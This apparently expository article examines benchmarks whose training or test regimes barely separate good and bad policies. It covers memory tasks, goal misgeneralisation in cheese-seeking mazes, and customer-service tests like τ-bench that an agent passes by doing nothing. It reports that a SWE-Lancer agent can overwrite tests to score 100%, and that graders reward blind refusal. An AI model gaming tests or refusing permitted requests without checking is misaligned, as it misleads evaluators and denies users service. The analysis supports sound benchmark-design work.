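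Tessera and colleagues also built a small game in which blind agents came much closer to the top score. At each step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose, and the team's reward is the accuracy of its predictions. Agents normally see their two neighbours' previous actions.

| Agents | All four learned together | Two replaced by fixed players after training |
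|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

When all four agents learn together, they can settle on habits such as always choosing the same action, so none of them needs to watch the others. These habits are useless with unfamiliar partners, and scores fall by about half whether or not the agents can see.

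The researchers then trained new agents alongside two fixed players that repeated a cycle of actions, starting from a random point in each episode. Agents with observations and memory learned to predict the cycles, while blind agents failed. The rules and rewards had not changed, so the change of partners alone made a nearly degenerate regime discriminative.

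## Memory tasks: checking that remembering raises the score

A task is *partially observable* if the agent's current observation leaves out part of the state, for example when several positions in a maze give the same view of a door. An agent may still be able to tell those positions apart if it remembers what it saw earlier.

The restricted class here is policies that act only on the current observation. Making a task long is not enough to rule them out. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026), a memory benchmark for mobile robots, notes that a long task needs no memory if each intermediate result makes the next action obvious, but even a short task needs memory if identical observations call for different actions.

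### Memory improvability

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, check such tasks by training one agent on the ordinary observations and another on observations that contain more of the state, with everything else kept as equal as possible. If the agent with more information scores clearly higher, they call the task *memory improvable*, because an agent could fill in some of the missing information by remembering. If the scores are similar, either the hidden information hardly matters or something else is limiting the agents' performance.

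This difference can be larger than the conditioning gap, which compares the best policy with memory to the best policy without it. Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups and the agent never sees which. Showing it the coin raises its success rate from 50% to 100%, but remembering earlier observations doesn't help.

Tao and colleagues use the game Battleship, in which a player fires at a grid to sink hidden ships, to show how much depends on the extra information. They describe three levels:

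- **The result of the last shot only.** An agent without memory that sees this much sets the floor.
- **Every earlier hit and miss, marked on a grid.** An agent with a perfect memory would know all this anyway, so this level sets a ceiling that memory can reach.
- **The positions of the ships as well.** This ceiling is usually out of reach, because no agent can remember what it has never seen.

In their version, four ships cover 14 squares of a 10-by-10 grid. Each shot costs 1 point and sinking all the ships earns 100. An agent that sees the ships needs 14 shots and scores 86. One that fires at random needs about 94 shots on average to hit all 14 squares, and scores about 6. Memory cannot close all of that 80-point gap, because an agent that can't see the ships finds them partly by luck. Tao and colleagues therefore used as their ceiling the score of a program that works out where the ships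 are likely to be from the hits and misses so far.

The floor is also higher than it first appears, because the rules block repeated shots, so even an agent without memory never fires at the same square twice. Like the list of available actions in StarCraft, this restriction gives the agent information it would otherwise have to remember.

### Popular tasks that fail the check

*Masked continuous control* is one of the most common tests of memory. Researchers simulate a walking or running robot and hide either its positions or its velocities from the agent. An agent that sees only positions can estimate velocities by comparing a few recent time steps.

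Tao and colleagues compared recurrent agents, whose networks carry information from one step to the next, with memoryless agents. The recurrent agents were trained on the masked observations, while the memoryless agents saw the full state, with 30 training runs for each. The recurrent agents did better more often than not, for instance when they saw only positions in the Ant and Walker tasks. The masked observations contain nothing that the full state lacks, so this advantage must come from the type of network or the way it trains. A recurrent agent's lead over a memoryless one on the masked task could have the same cause. Tao and colleagues included only two of these tasks, Walker and HalfCheetah with velocities alone, in their benchmark, POBAX.

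Ordinary training settings also change the scores. On velocity-only Walker, widening the networks from 32 to 64 units improved performance, and widening them to 256 improved it again, but by less. In a small maze, Tao and colleagues compared 64 and 256 parallel copies of the environment, with the same total experience. Using more copies means fewer but larger updates to the network, and performance was generally better with 256. If a memory agent has a wider network or more copies than its baseline, researchers could easily mistake the resulting improvement for an effect of memory.

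POBAX therefore fixes both settings for each task, at values that let the floor and ceiling agents learn. This makes comparisons fairer, but it also means that memory improvability is a property of the task and the training settings together, so the same task might fail the check with a narrower network.

Benchmarks for language-model agents can have a similar weakness. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, classes only 5.2% of the tasks in the older benchmark AndroidWorld as memory-intensive, compared with 89.8% of its own. An agent could fail every memory-intensive task in AndroidWorld and still score almost 95%. *MemGUI-Bench* also found that removing short-term memory from four existing agents left them barely able to function. This is limited evidence that the tasks require memory, because an agent designed to work without it might do much better than one that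 has lost a part it relied on.

### Floors and ceilings in POBAX

Tao and colleagues plot their POBAX results as learning curves, but the rules of three tasks are simple enough to work out what an agent would score with no memory and with perfect memory. In T-Maze, the agent sees at the start whether the reward lies up or down, walks along a corridor of 10 squares, and then has to turn towards the reward. The correct turn scores 4 points and the wrong one scores −0.1. An agent without memory can only guess, so it averages 1.95.

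In RockSample, a rover earns 10 points for each good rock it samples, loses 10 for each bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid to the east. Each rock is good or bad independently of the others, and the ceiling below is based on the assumption that both are equally likely. The rover can check a rock from anywhere, but its sensor is more reliable at close range.

| Task | What the agent must remember | Score without memory | Ceiling |
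|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 10 squares | which way to turn | 1.95 | 4 |
| RockSample, 11 rocks | which rocks it has checked, and the results | at least 10 (leave at once) | 65 |
| Battleship, 10 × 10 | earlier shots and their results | at least 6 (fire at random) | below 86 |

These are average scores before discounting. Only the T-Maze row gives the exact maximum for a memoryless policy, which is 1.95. An agent that reliably scores higher on that task must be using its memory.

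RockSample's true floor is probably well above 10. A rover standing on a rock gets a perfectly reliable reading when it checks, and can sample the rock if the next observation shows that it is good. It needs memory only to avoid checking a bad rock repeatedly, because a bad reading looks the same as no reading. A memoryless policy can get round this by sometimes moving on at random. If it moves on 10% of the time and otherwise checks, it collects 90% of the good rocks on its route but wastes about nine checks on each bad one. The wasted checks matter if the agent discounts later rewards. If a trained memoryless agent never learns to move on at random, the gap will look larger than it is.

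Tao and colleagues tested three memory algorithms on POBAX: PPO with a recurrent network, recurrent PPO with an extra training term designed for partial observability, and PPO with Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its earlier internal states. They ran each algorithm 30 times per task. They report that all three scored above the memoryless agent but below the agent given more information. They conclude that the gains most likely come from memory.

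That conclusion is reasonable overall, but "everything else equal" does not hold for every task. In RockSample, the ceiling agent had a recurrent network and the floor agent did not, because the recurrent network learned better even from the fuller observations. Some of the gap between their scores therefore comes from the network. In the two tasks where the robot is observed through a camera, the floor agent learned from 32-by-32-pixel images while the ceiling agent received 18 or 27 numbers, so the gap also includes the difficulty of learning from images. A recurrent network whose memory is wiped at every step would make a cleaner floor, because it would differ from the memory agent only in what it could remember.

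### Separating memory from the network

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten video games in pairs, with one version showing the full state and the other hiding part of it. Both versions use the same kind of image and the same actions, so one network can play either. They then split an agent's score using two differences:

observability gap = score of memory agent with full view − score of memory agent with partial view

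memory bias = score of memory agent with full view − score of memoryless agent with full view

The observability gap is how much a memory agent's score drops when it has to infer the hidden state. Memory bias is how much the score changes when a memory network is added to an agent that has a full view and so nothing to remember. A memory agent's score with a partial view equals the memoryless agent's score with a full view, plus the memory bias, minus the observability gap.

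Two of the seven memory networks tested, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same average score with a partial view, 0.469 and 0.471. GDN's observability gap was 0.090 smaller, but its memory bias was 0.091 more negative. GDN was apparently better at recovering the hidden state but harder to train, and the two effects cancelled out, so the average scores alone don't show the difference.

Memory bias was negative for all the networks, so adding memory made agents worse at games they could see in full. In masked continuous control, recurrent networks seem to have helped for reasons unrelated to memory. The confounding effect can therefore raise or lower scores, and an evaluator has to measure it for each task.

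Both measures are good for comparing memory networks, but they can't show that a game requires memory, because neither uses a memoryless agent with a partial view as the lower baseline.

Wang and colleagues also examined what the trained agents' value estimates depended on. With a full view, the agents needed only the current image, but images from the first two-thirds of an episode still substantially influenced the estimates. Corrupting a single past image could change an agent's later actions. Like the SAC agent that relied on a sensor it didn't need, these agents conditioned on information that didn't help them.

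### Memory Gym's simple baselines

Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Gym*, compared memory agents with several cheaper alternatives. One saw only the current image. Others saw the last 4 or 16 images, which engineers call *frame stacking*, and another saw the current image and a clock. They trained these baselines on three games:

- In *Mortar Mayhem*, the agent watches a list of ten movement commands and then carries them out in order.
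- In *Mystery Path*, it follows an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it falls off.
- In *Searing Spotlights*, it crosses a dark room to collect a coin and reach an exit while avoiding moving lights.

In a simplified version of Mortar Mayhem, the whole list of commands stayed in view, but the memoryless agent still failed because it didn't know which command came next. Agents given stacked frames completed about 4.7 or 7.3 of the ten commands, depending on the number of images, while the agent with a clock completed 9.6. With the list in view, the clock supplied nearly everything the agent would otherwise have had to remember. *RMBench* describes the general problem that any long task can appear memory-free if the evaluator splits it into steps and labels the current one.

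In Mystery Path with the start and goal visible, the memoryless agent succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 42% for the agent given 4 stacked images and 49% for the agent given a clock. Stacking 16 images was enough for an effective policy, so this version tests only short-term memory. When Pleines and colleagues hid the start and goal, or showed the commands only once, the simple baselines failed and only the recurrent and transformer agents did well.

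Memory Gym provides more direct evidence than POBAX in one respect, because it compares agents with and without memory on the same game and doesn't need a better-informed agent. The frame-stacking results also indicate how much memory a game needs. But Pleines and colleagues did not tune the simple baselines, which might have scored higher with tuning.

### A missing gap can mean a failed learner

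Both benchmarks estimate the gap by training agents. When the estimate is close to zero, the task may be degenerate, or the memory agent may have failed to learn.

A learner's failure can be misleading. In Searing Spotlights, a recurrent agent did badly because of a training setting, though Pleines and colleagues had suspected that the spotlights disrupted recurrent networks. In a version with everything permanently visible, the agent succeeded only 43% of the time under their earlier settings, while a memoryless agent reached 96%. The cause was a routine step in PPO that rescales the estimates of how much better an action was than expected. In this game, the step enlarged tiny estimates enormously, which made the updates to the network too big. Switching it off raised the recurrent agent's success rate to 100%.

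The choice of memory network can have as large an effect. *ELMUR* (2025) reports scores for agents trained by imitation to balance a pole while seeing positions but not velocities. An agent without memory scored 0.15, one with an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) scored 0.17, and one with ELMUR's own memory network scored a perfect 1.00. With only the first two scores, the task would look degenerate.

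The evidence on Battleship conflicts. Earlier results from POPGym, another collection of memory tasks, suggested that memory doesn't help in this game, which Tao and colleagues attribute to untuned training settings. The scores in *ELMUR* agree with those earlier results. An expert recurrent agent scored −0.40 on both POPGym's medium and hard boards, while random play scored −0.41 on medium and −0.39 on hard. Remembering hits and misses must help a competent player, so the recurrent agent had almost certainly failed to learn.

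Agents may also never get far enough for memory to matter. In *JAXenstein* (2026), a set of first-person mazes, a recurrent agent without a good exploration method couldn't learn even a small, simple maze. If a memoryless agent fails there too, the measured gap between the two is zero whether or not the maze requires memory.

One way to avoid the problem is to analyse the task without training anything. RMBench does this by counting the past observations that an optimal policy needs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) defines a related quantity, the minimum information that must pass from the earlier steps of a task to the later ones. For T-Maze, this is one bit (up or down).

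A failed learner can't make a task look degenerate under these measures, but they don't show how much remembering raises the score. If the wrong turn in T-Maze gave a reward of 3.9 instead of −0.1, the best policy would still need to remember one bit, but guessing would score an average of 3.95 out of 4. The conditioning gap would shrink from 2.05 points to 0.05.

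## Mazes in which the goal is almost always in the same place

In the last example, the conditioning gap was small because a wrong turn had little effect on the score. The gap can also be small because the choice rarely matters. An agent trained in such a regime can score almost perfectly while pursuing the wrong goal.

This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training, then competently pursues it when the two differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent could still avoid obstacles,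 but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the developer gives the model an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by treating the coin as invisible, which gives a baseline for policies that can't see it. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so it had not learned to ignore the coin completely.

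### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the *proxy goal* is to reach the corner. They sort levels into two kinds:

- In a **non-distinguishing** level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other.
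- In a **distinguishing** level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does worse than the best policy for the intended goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can run to the corner and stay there.

The words "at least one" matter because a mouse heading for the corner may pass over the cheese on its way, so an agent with the wrong goal can still get the reward.

A regime is degenerate if none of its levels distinguish the goal from the proxy, and the restricted class is then the policies that pursue the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers the strictest case, in which two goals have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training, and proves that training may then produce an agent that is capable everywhere but pursues the wrong goal in new situations. More training on the same levels gives the agent no reason to change, because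 its score is already perfect.

### What an average score shows

Suppose a share α of episodes separates the two goals, and a corner-seeking agent earns nothing in them. Its average loss is then

average loss = α × return at stake

If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and α is 0.001, an agent that always finds the cheese averages 1 and a corner-seeking agent averages 0.999.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified maze for which the loss can be calculated exactly. The maze is an open 11-by-11 grid with 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese. Reaching the cheese on move T earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor, so shorter routes earn more.

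Their α is the share of episodes in which the cheese is placed at random. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. Random placement occasionally puts it there too, so the share of episodes with the cheese elsewhere is α × 120/121. At α = 0.6, the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of episodes, although they put it at about a third in the caption to their main example.

A corner-seeking mouse earns a little in the random episodes. From a random start, a shortest path to the corner crosses on average 10 of the other 120 squares, so the mouse runs into the cheese in one random episode out of twelve. With γ = 0.98, and enough time to cross the grid, the average returns are:

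| Share of random episodes (α) | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.840 | 0.760 | 0.081 |
| 0.6 | 0.864 | 0.379 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.075 | 0.807 |

The difference in score between the two policies is about 0.81 × α. At α = 0.001, this is a tenth of a percent of the score. A test of 256 episodes then has a 77% chance of containing no random placement. If an evaluator ran the two policies on separate episodes, each policy would need about 70,000 episodes for the difference to reach twice its standard error, because returns also vary with the mouse's starting distance.

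The conditioning gap may be even smaller than this difference. A mouse that can't see the cheese but has a memory could search the rest of the grid after finding the corner empty, and so do better than one that stays there.

### How training stalls at the corner

*Regret* is the best attainable expected return minus the return a policy earns, so the last column of the table is the corner-seeking mouse's regret. Elliott and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The grid is small enough for them to compute the regret exactly at each stage of training.

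The agents' policies fell into a few types. The figures below follow from the rules of the grid, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Policy | What it responds to | Random episodes in which it finds the cheese | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: move left or up with equal probability | nothing | 8% | above 0.48 |
| 2a: take a shortest path to the corner | the mouse's position | 8% | 0.48 |
| 2b: the same, but through the cheese if it is on the way | the mouse's position and, in some cases, the cheese | 29% | 0.37 |
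| 3: take a shortest path to the cheese | the positions of both | 100% | 0 |

Elliott and colleagues describe policies 1 and 2a as constant, but only policy 1 is. A mouse following policy 2a ignores the cheese, but its action still depends on its own position, because it has to turn left when it reaches the top wall. A mouse following policy 1 finds the cheese just as often but more slowly, because it wastes moves pushing against the walls.

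In a typical run, the agent moved from random behaviour to policy 1, then to 2b and finally to 3. It stayed at policies 1 and 2b for long periods and changed between them relatively quickly. Elliott and colleagues ran 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve settings, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99. All the settings led to policy 1 early. The number of training steps from there to policy 2b closely followed a simple formula:

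steps ≈ 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ) − 180

This gives about 990 steps at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and about 740 if γ falls to 0.97. A higher discount factor slows the change because wasted moves then reduce the discounted return by less. More random episodes also slow it, presumably because the corner is then a less useful destination. At γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, the agents went straight from policy 1 to policy 3, skipping policy 2b.

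Stopping too early can therefore leave an agent with the wrong goal even when the regime is strongly discriminative. In the main example, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, stopping after 2,000 steps would have left the mouse heading for the corner and getting only 57% of the attainable return. This resembles the collapse to constant policies in the donation game, except that policy 2b is partly conditional.

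Elliott and colleagues explain the plateaus by a trade-off between regret and complexity. Their measure of complexity, the *local learning coefficient*, reflects how precisely the network's weights must be set to keep regret low. It averaged 28 for policy 1, 126 for the second phase and 329 for policy 3, over 25 runs. They prove that an idealised Bayesian learner may prefer a simpler policy with higher regret until the number of episodes n is large enough that

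n / log n > (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

The difference in regret between policies 2b and 3 is proportional to α, so halving α should slightly more than double the experience needed to leave the corner. This is a rough guide, because nobody has worked out how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner, and the experiments that timed these changes used no α below 0.4.

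### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares of distinguishing levels, from 10% down to 0.001%. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. They first prove that this policy may pursue the proxy goal on every level if α, the share of distinguishing levels, is no greater than ε. A policy that does so loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Whether training finds such a policy depends on which of the near-optimal policies is easiest to learn.

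They used three kinds of maze:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the proxy goal is the top-left corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is the dish.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is usually sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

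Here α is the share of levels that come from a generator that mostly produces distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of that generator's levels are not distinguishing because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so the true share of distinguishing levels is a little below α.

With *domain randomisation*, which is ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the agents learned the wrong goal unless the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to greatly improve results in CoinRun.

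These thresholds depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares.

Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of training gave worse results than most of the alternative methods below gave in 200 million.

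### Training on the levels with the most regret

The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. A corner-seeking mouse incurs no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary that chooses levels to maximise regret will therefore keep choosing levels with the cheese outside the corner, however rare they were at first. The factor α disappears from the loss, and the agent must learn the intended goal to reduce its regret.

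This objective is called *minimax regret*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes a perfect adversary and an agent that can see the whole level. The reward must also be correct on the rare levels.

Choosing the levels with the lowest *return* does not work. With this method, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels in Cheese in the Corner for most values of α. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, because no policy could do better.

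The experiments tested two practical approximations, PLR and ACCEL. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels to create similar ones. Both methods require the best attainable return on a level, which was either estimated from the highest return seen so far or calculated with a program that solves the maze.

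| Maze | Ordinary training fails below about | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | every version works at 1%, and some work lower |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | works at some shares where ordinary training fails |
| Keys and Chests | 10% | ACCEL with calculated returns works at every positive share tested; with estimated returns it does worse than ordinary training |

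ACCEL with calculated returns succeeded in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 came from the distinguishing generator. But the best return can rarely be calculated outside such small worlds, and estimating it from the highest return seen so far failed badly in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the estimate is too low. The regret then appears small, and the method selects too few of the levels it should. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is a more recent attempt to improve such estimates.

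The methods also depend on finding a distinguishing level. PLR can only repeat levels it has already sampled, and the main version of ACCEL could change walls and starting positions but not move the cheese out of the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that turned ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even at α = 0. A developer who suspects a particular proxy may therefore do better to create distinguishing levels for it than to wait for the method to find them.

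### A test that hides the failure and training that causes it

An agent may learn the wrong goal from nearly degenerate training, because pursuing that goal loses almost no reward. A degenerate test doesn't affect what the agent learns, but it can't show which goal it learned.

In both cheese mazes, agents trained by every method and at every share scored well on non-distinguishing levels, so all of them would have passed a test made of typical training levels. Testing with the cheese moved reveals the failure without correcting it. Moving the cheese during training can correct the failure, but a test with the cheese always in the corner would not show the improvement.

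When Elliott and colleagues measured their agents' regret with the cheese always in the corner, it was zero both before and after the change from policy 2b to policy 3. Their complexity estimate often spiked or changed direction at that moment, so it may contain information that regret lacks. But the estimate varied too much between runs to be a dependable test.

A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent cannot navigate the maze. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well the agents achieved the proxy goal on the same levels. Agents that missed the cheese often reached the corner or the dish, so they could still navigate.

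Even an average over distinguishing levels can hide failures. The researchers tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with better methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels found the cheese in more places, but some still did badly at certain positions.

Moving the cheese a short distance may not be enough either. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around one corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Placing the cheese two squares from the corner distinguishes an agent that goes to the cheese from one that goes to the corner, but not very well from one that goes to that part of the maze.

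The proxy can also be a feature such as colour, rather than a place. In another of their experiments, the goal in training was a yellow line, and in the test the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on a larger scale and found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape. Each training maze contained only one object, so an agent would have earned the same reward by preferring the colour, preferring the shape or going to any object at all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, a single score per object correctly predicted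 which object an agent would choose more often.

Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then another. After the second stage, they were still attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked those features. Choosing the right test therefore requires knowing the earlier training goal as well as the most recent one.

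## Service and safety tests that an agent can pass by doing nothing

When the right response to a request is to change nothing, a language-model agent that never does anything will pass the test, just as a mouse that always runs to the corner does well as long as the cheese is there.

The best-known case is *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the company Sierra's test of customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer, and another, the agent under test, handles the request. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, in which customers book, change or cancel flights. The policy forbids some requests. For example, a customer can't cancel a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking it, so the agent should refuse.

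### How silence earns full marks

The score for a task is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

reward = (final database is correct) × (replies contain the required text)

Annotators define the correct final database by listing the changes the agent should make. If the agent should refuse, the list is empty, so the correct database is the initial one. Many of these tasks require no text either, so an agent that never speaks or acts scores 1 on them.

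Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested two trivial agents on Sierra's *tau-bench*. One returned immediately without doing anything, and passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The other output all the data it had and passed 40% and 9.6%, because it also satisfied a few tasks whose required text was as short as "4". Yao and colleagues' GPT-4o agent had passed about 35% of the airline tasks, while the benchmark's code repository lists GPT-4o at 42%. GPT-4o therefore ranks below the do-nothing agent on the first figure and above it on the second, but with only 50 airline tasks, neither figure is clearly different from 38%.

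The airline set as a whole is still discriminative. A perfect agent would score 100%, 60 points more than the better of the two trivial agents. But on 19 of the 50 tasks a constant policy is optimal, and the total doesn't show how an agent did on the other 31. An agent that scores 56% has passed 28 tasks, which may be all 19 that a silent agent passes plus 9 of the rest, or 28 of the rest and none of the 19.

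On Princeton University's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, 13 of the 26 entries score below 38%, and the best two score 56%. Like Finley's tornado forecasts, an agent that scores below 38% may be responding to the situation but making mistakes that lower its score. The lowest entry passed 5 tasks, so it failed at least 14 that it could have passed by staying silent. Unless its runs ended early, it probably made changes that it should have refused.

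Errors in the benchmark also lower the scores of agents that try. Princeton's notes on *τ-bench (airline, original)* report known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined records of what agents did on these tasks and concluded that such problems had led evaluators to understate performance by nearly 50% on one measure.

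That measure is pass^5, the chance that an agent passes a task on all five of five attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to reward reliability. GPT-4o's retail score falls from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight, while the silent agent's airline score is 38% for any number of attempts. Requiring consistency therefore makes a constant policy look better relative to agents that sometimes succeed at harder tasks.

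Yao and colleagues had warned that a full reward might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could earn one after returning an order without asking the customer to confirm. Later users have been less careful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database check as capturing both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions, but it captures neither on the 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

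### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found the silent agent's score while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for tests in which an AI agent carries out a task in several steps. It has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** a positive result from the grader means that the agent really did the task.
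- **Reporting:** the developers disclose flaws, give measures of statistical uncertainty and include baselines. One item asks for the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. Eight had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation. The scores below, from the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, are percentages of the applicable checks.

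| Benchmark | Outcome | Task | Reporting | Main measured problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92 | – |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69 | – |
| GAIA | 100 | 60 | 54 | – |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46 | silence passes 38% of airline tasks |
| OSWorld | 67 | 80 | 46 | changes to live websites lower an agent's score by 28 points in one section |
| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 54 | an agent can overwrite the tests and score 100% |
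| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 31 | wrong code can pass on about 5% of tasks |
| BIRD | 50 | 60 | 46 | about 12% of reference answers in a sample were wrong |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46 | scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 54 | the share of correct programs is 31 points too high |

These scores don't measure how badly a flaw distorts the results, because every check counts equally. For example, SWE-Lancer gets half marks for outcome validity even though an agent can score 100% on the benchmark without completing any tasks.

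Zhu and colleagues are also inconsistent about τ-bench. In their introduction, they use the silent agent as an example of poor task validity, but on the website they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and half marks for outcome validity. Either classification is defensible, because the agent passes without the capability and the grader can't distinguish a considered refusal from silence.

Two benchmarks besides τ-bench reward constant policies, though most of the problems in the table are unrelated to such policies. WebArena includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A", and its language-model judge accepts an empty reply to them.

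The task in KernelBench is to write a fast program that computes a given function, and the program is tested on random inputs. One of the functions is relu(x − 2), which returns 0 whenever x is below 2. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, a program that ignores its input and returns 0 passes. Adding inputs above 2 would make it fail. Another function is the mean of softmax(x). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n whatever x is. A program that always returns 1/n is therefore correct, and no choice of inputs can distinguish it from one that computes the softmax.

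The reporting item on trivial agents matters most here, and it takes almost no effort to satisfy. Zhu and colleagues wrote an example report for BIRD, which tests whether an agent can translate questions into database queries. In it, an agent that does nothing scores 0%, which they say confirms that the evaluation is rigorous. But an empty reply was unlikely to match a query's result, so the 0% is weak evidence of rigour. On τ-bench, the agent that output everything scored higher than the one that did nothing. A developer should therefore try several trivial agents and report the best score, since the conditioning gap depends on the best restricted policy.

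### What the successors of τ-bench changed

Sierra has since released τ²-bench, which adds telephone support, and τ³-bench, which adds banking and voice calls. The documentation for EvalScope's *τ²-bench* reproduces an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a booking and the agent should refuse. The task lists no expected actions and no required information, but it does give a judge a statement to check, "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation". A silent agent would presumably fail that check.

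The standard airline score doesn't take that statement into account. *When Should an Agent Refresh* (2026), which compares two releases, reports that airline scores still depended only on the database and the required text after the τ³-bench release of March 2026. The announcement of Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes many fixes to individual tasks, including wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions, but doesn't mention the do-nothing agent. An agent that refused every request without looking anything up would still pass the airline tasks that require no database change and no particular text.

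The March release changed the scoring of 112 of the 114 retail tasks to combine the database check with a language model's judgement of a list of statements, but only 40 of those tasks list any statements. A retail task that requires no change to the database is therefore protected against an agent that does nothing only if it is one of the 40.

The telephone tasks are harder to pass by doing nothing because their score depends on the state of the customer's phone. An agent that leaves a broken connection alone should fail.

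Benchmarks built on τ²-bench have inherited its scoring. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses 50 airline cases and has a language model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but gives that judgement zero weight in the score so that results stay comparable with the original. *SpeechGym* (2026) uses the τ²-bench evaluator both to train and to test voice agents. Rewarding inaction can do more harm in training than in testing, because on every task where inaction passes, the agent gets the same reward for refusing blindly as for checking the booking first.

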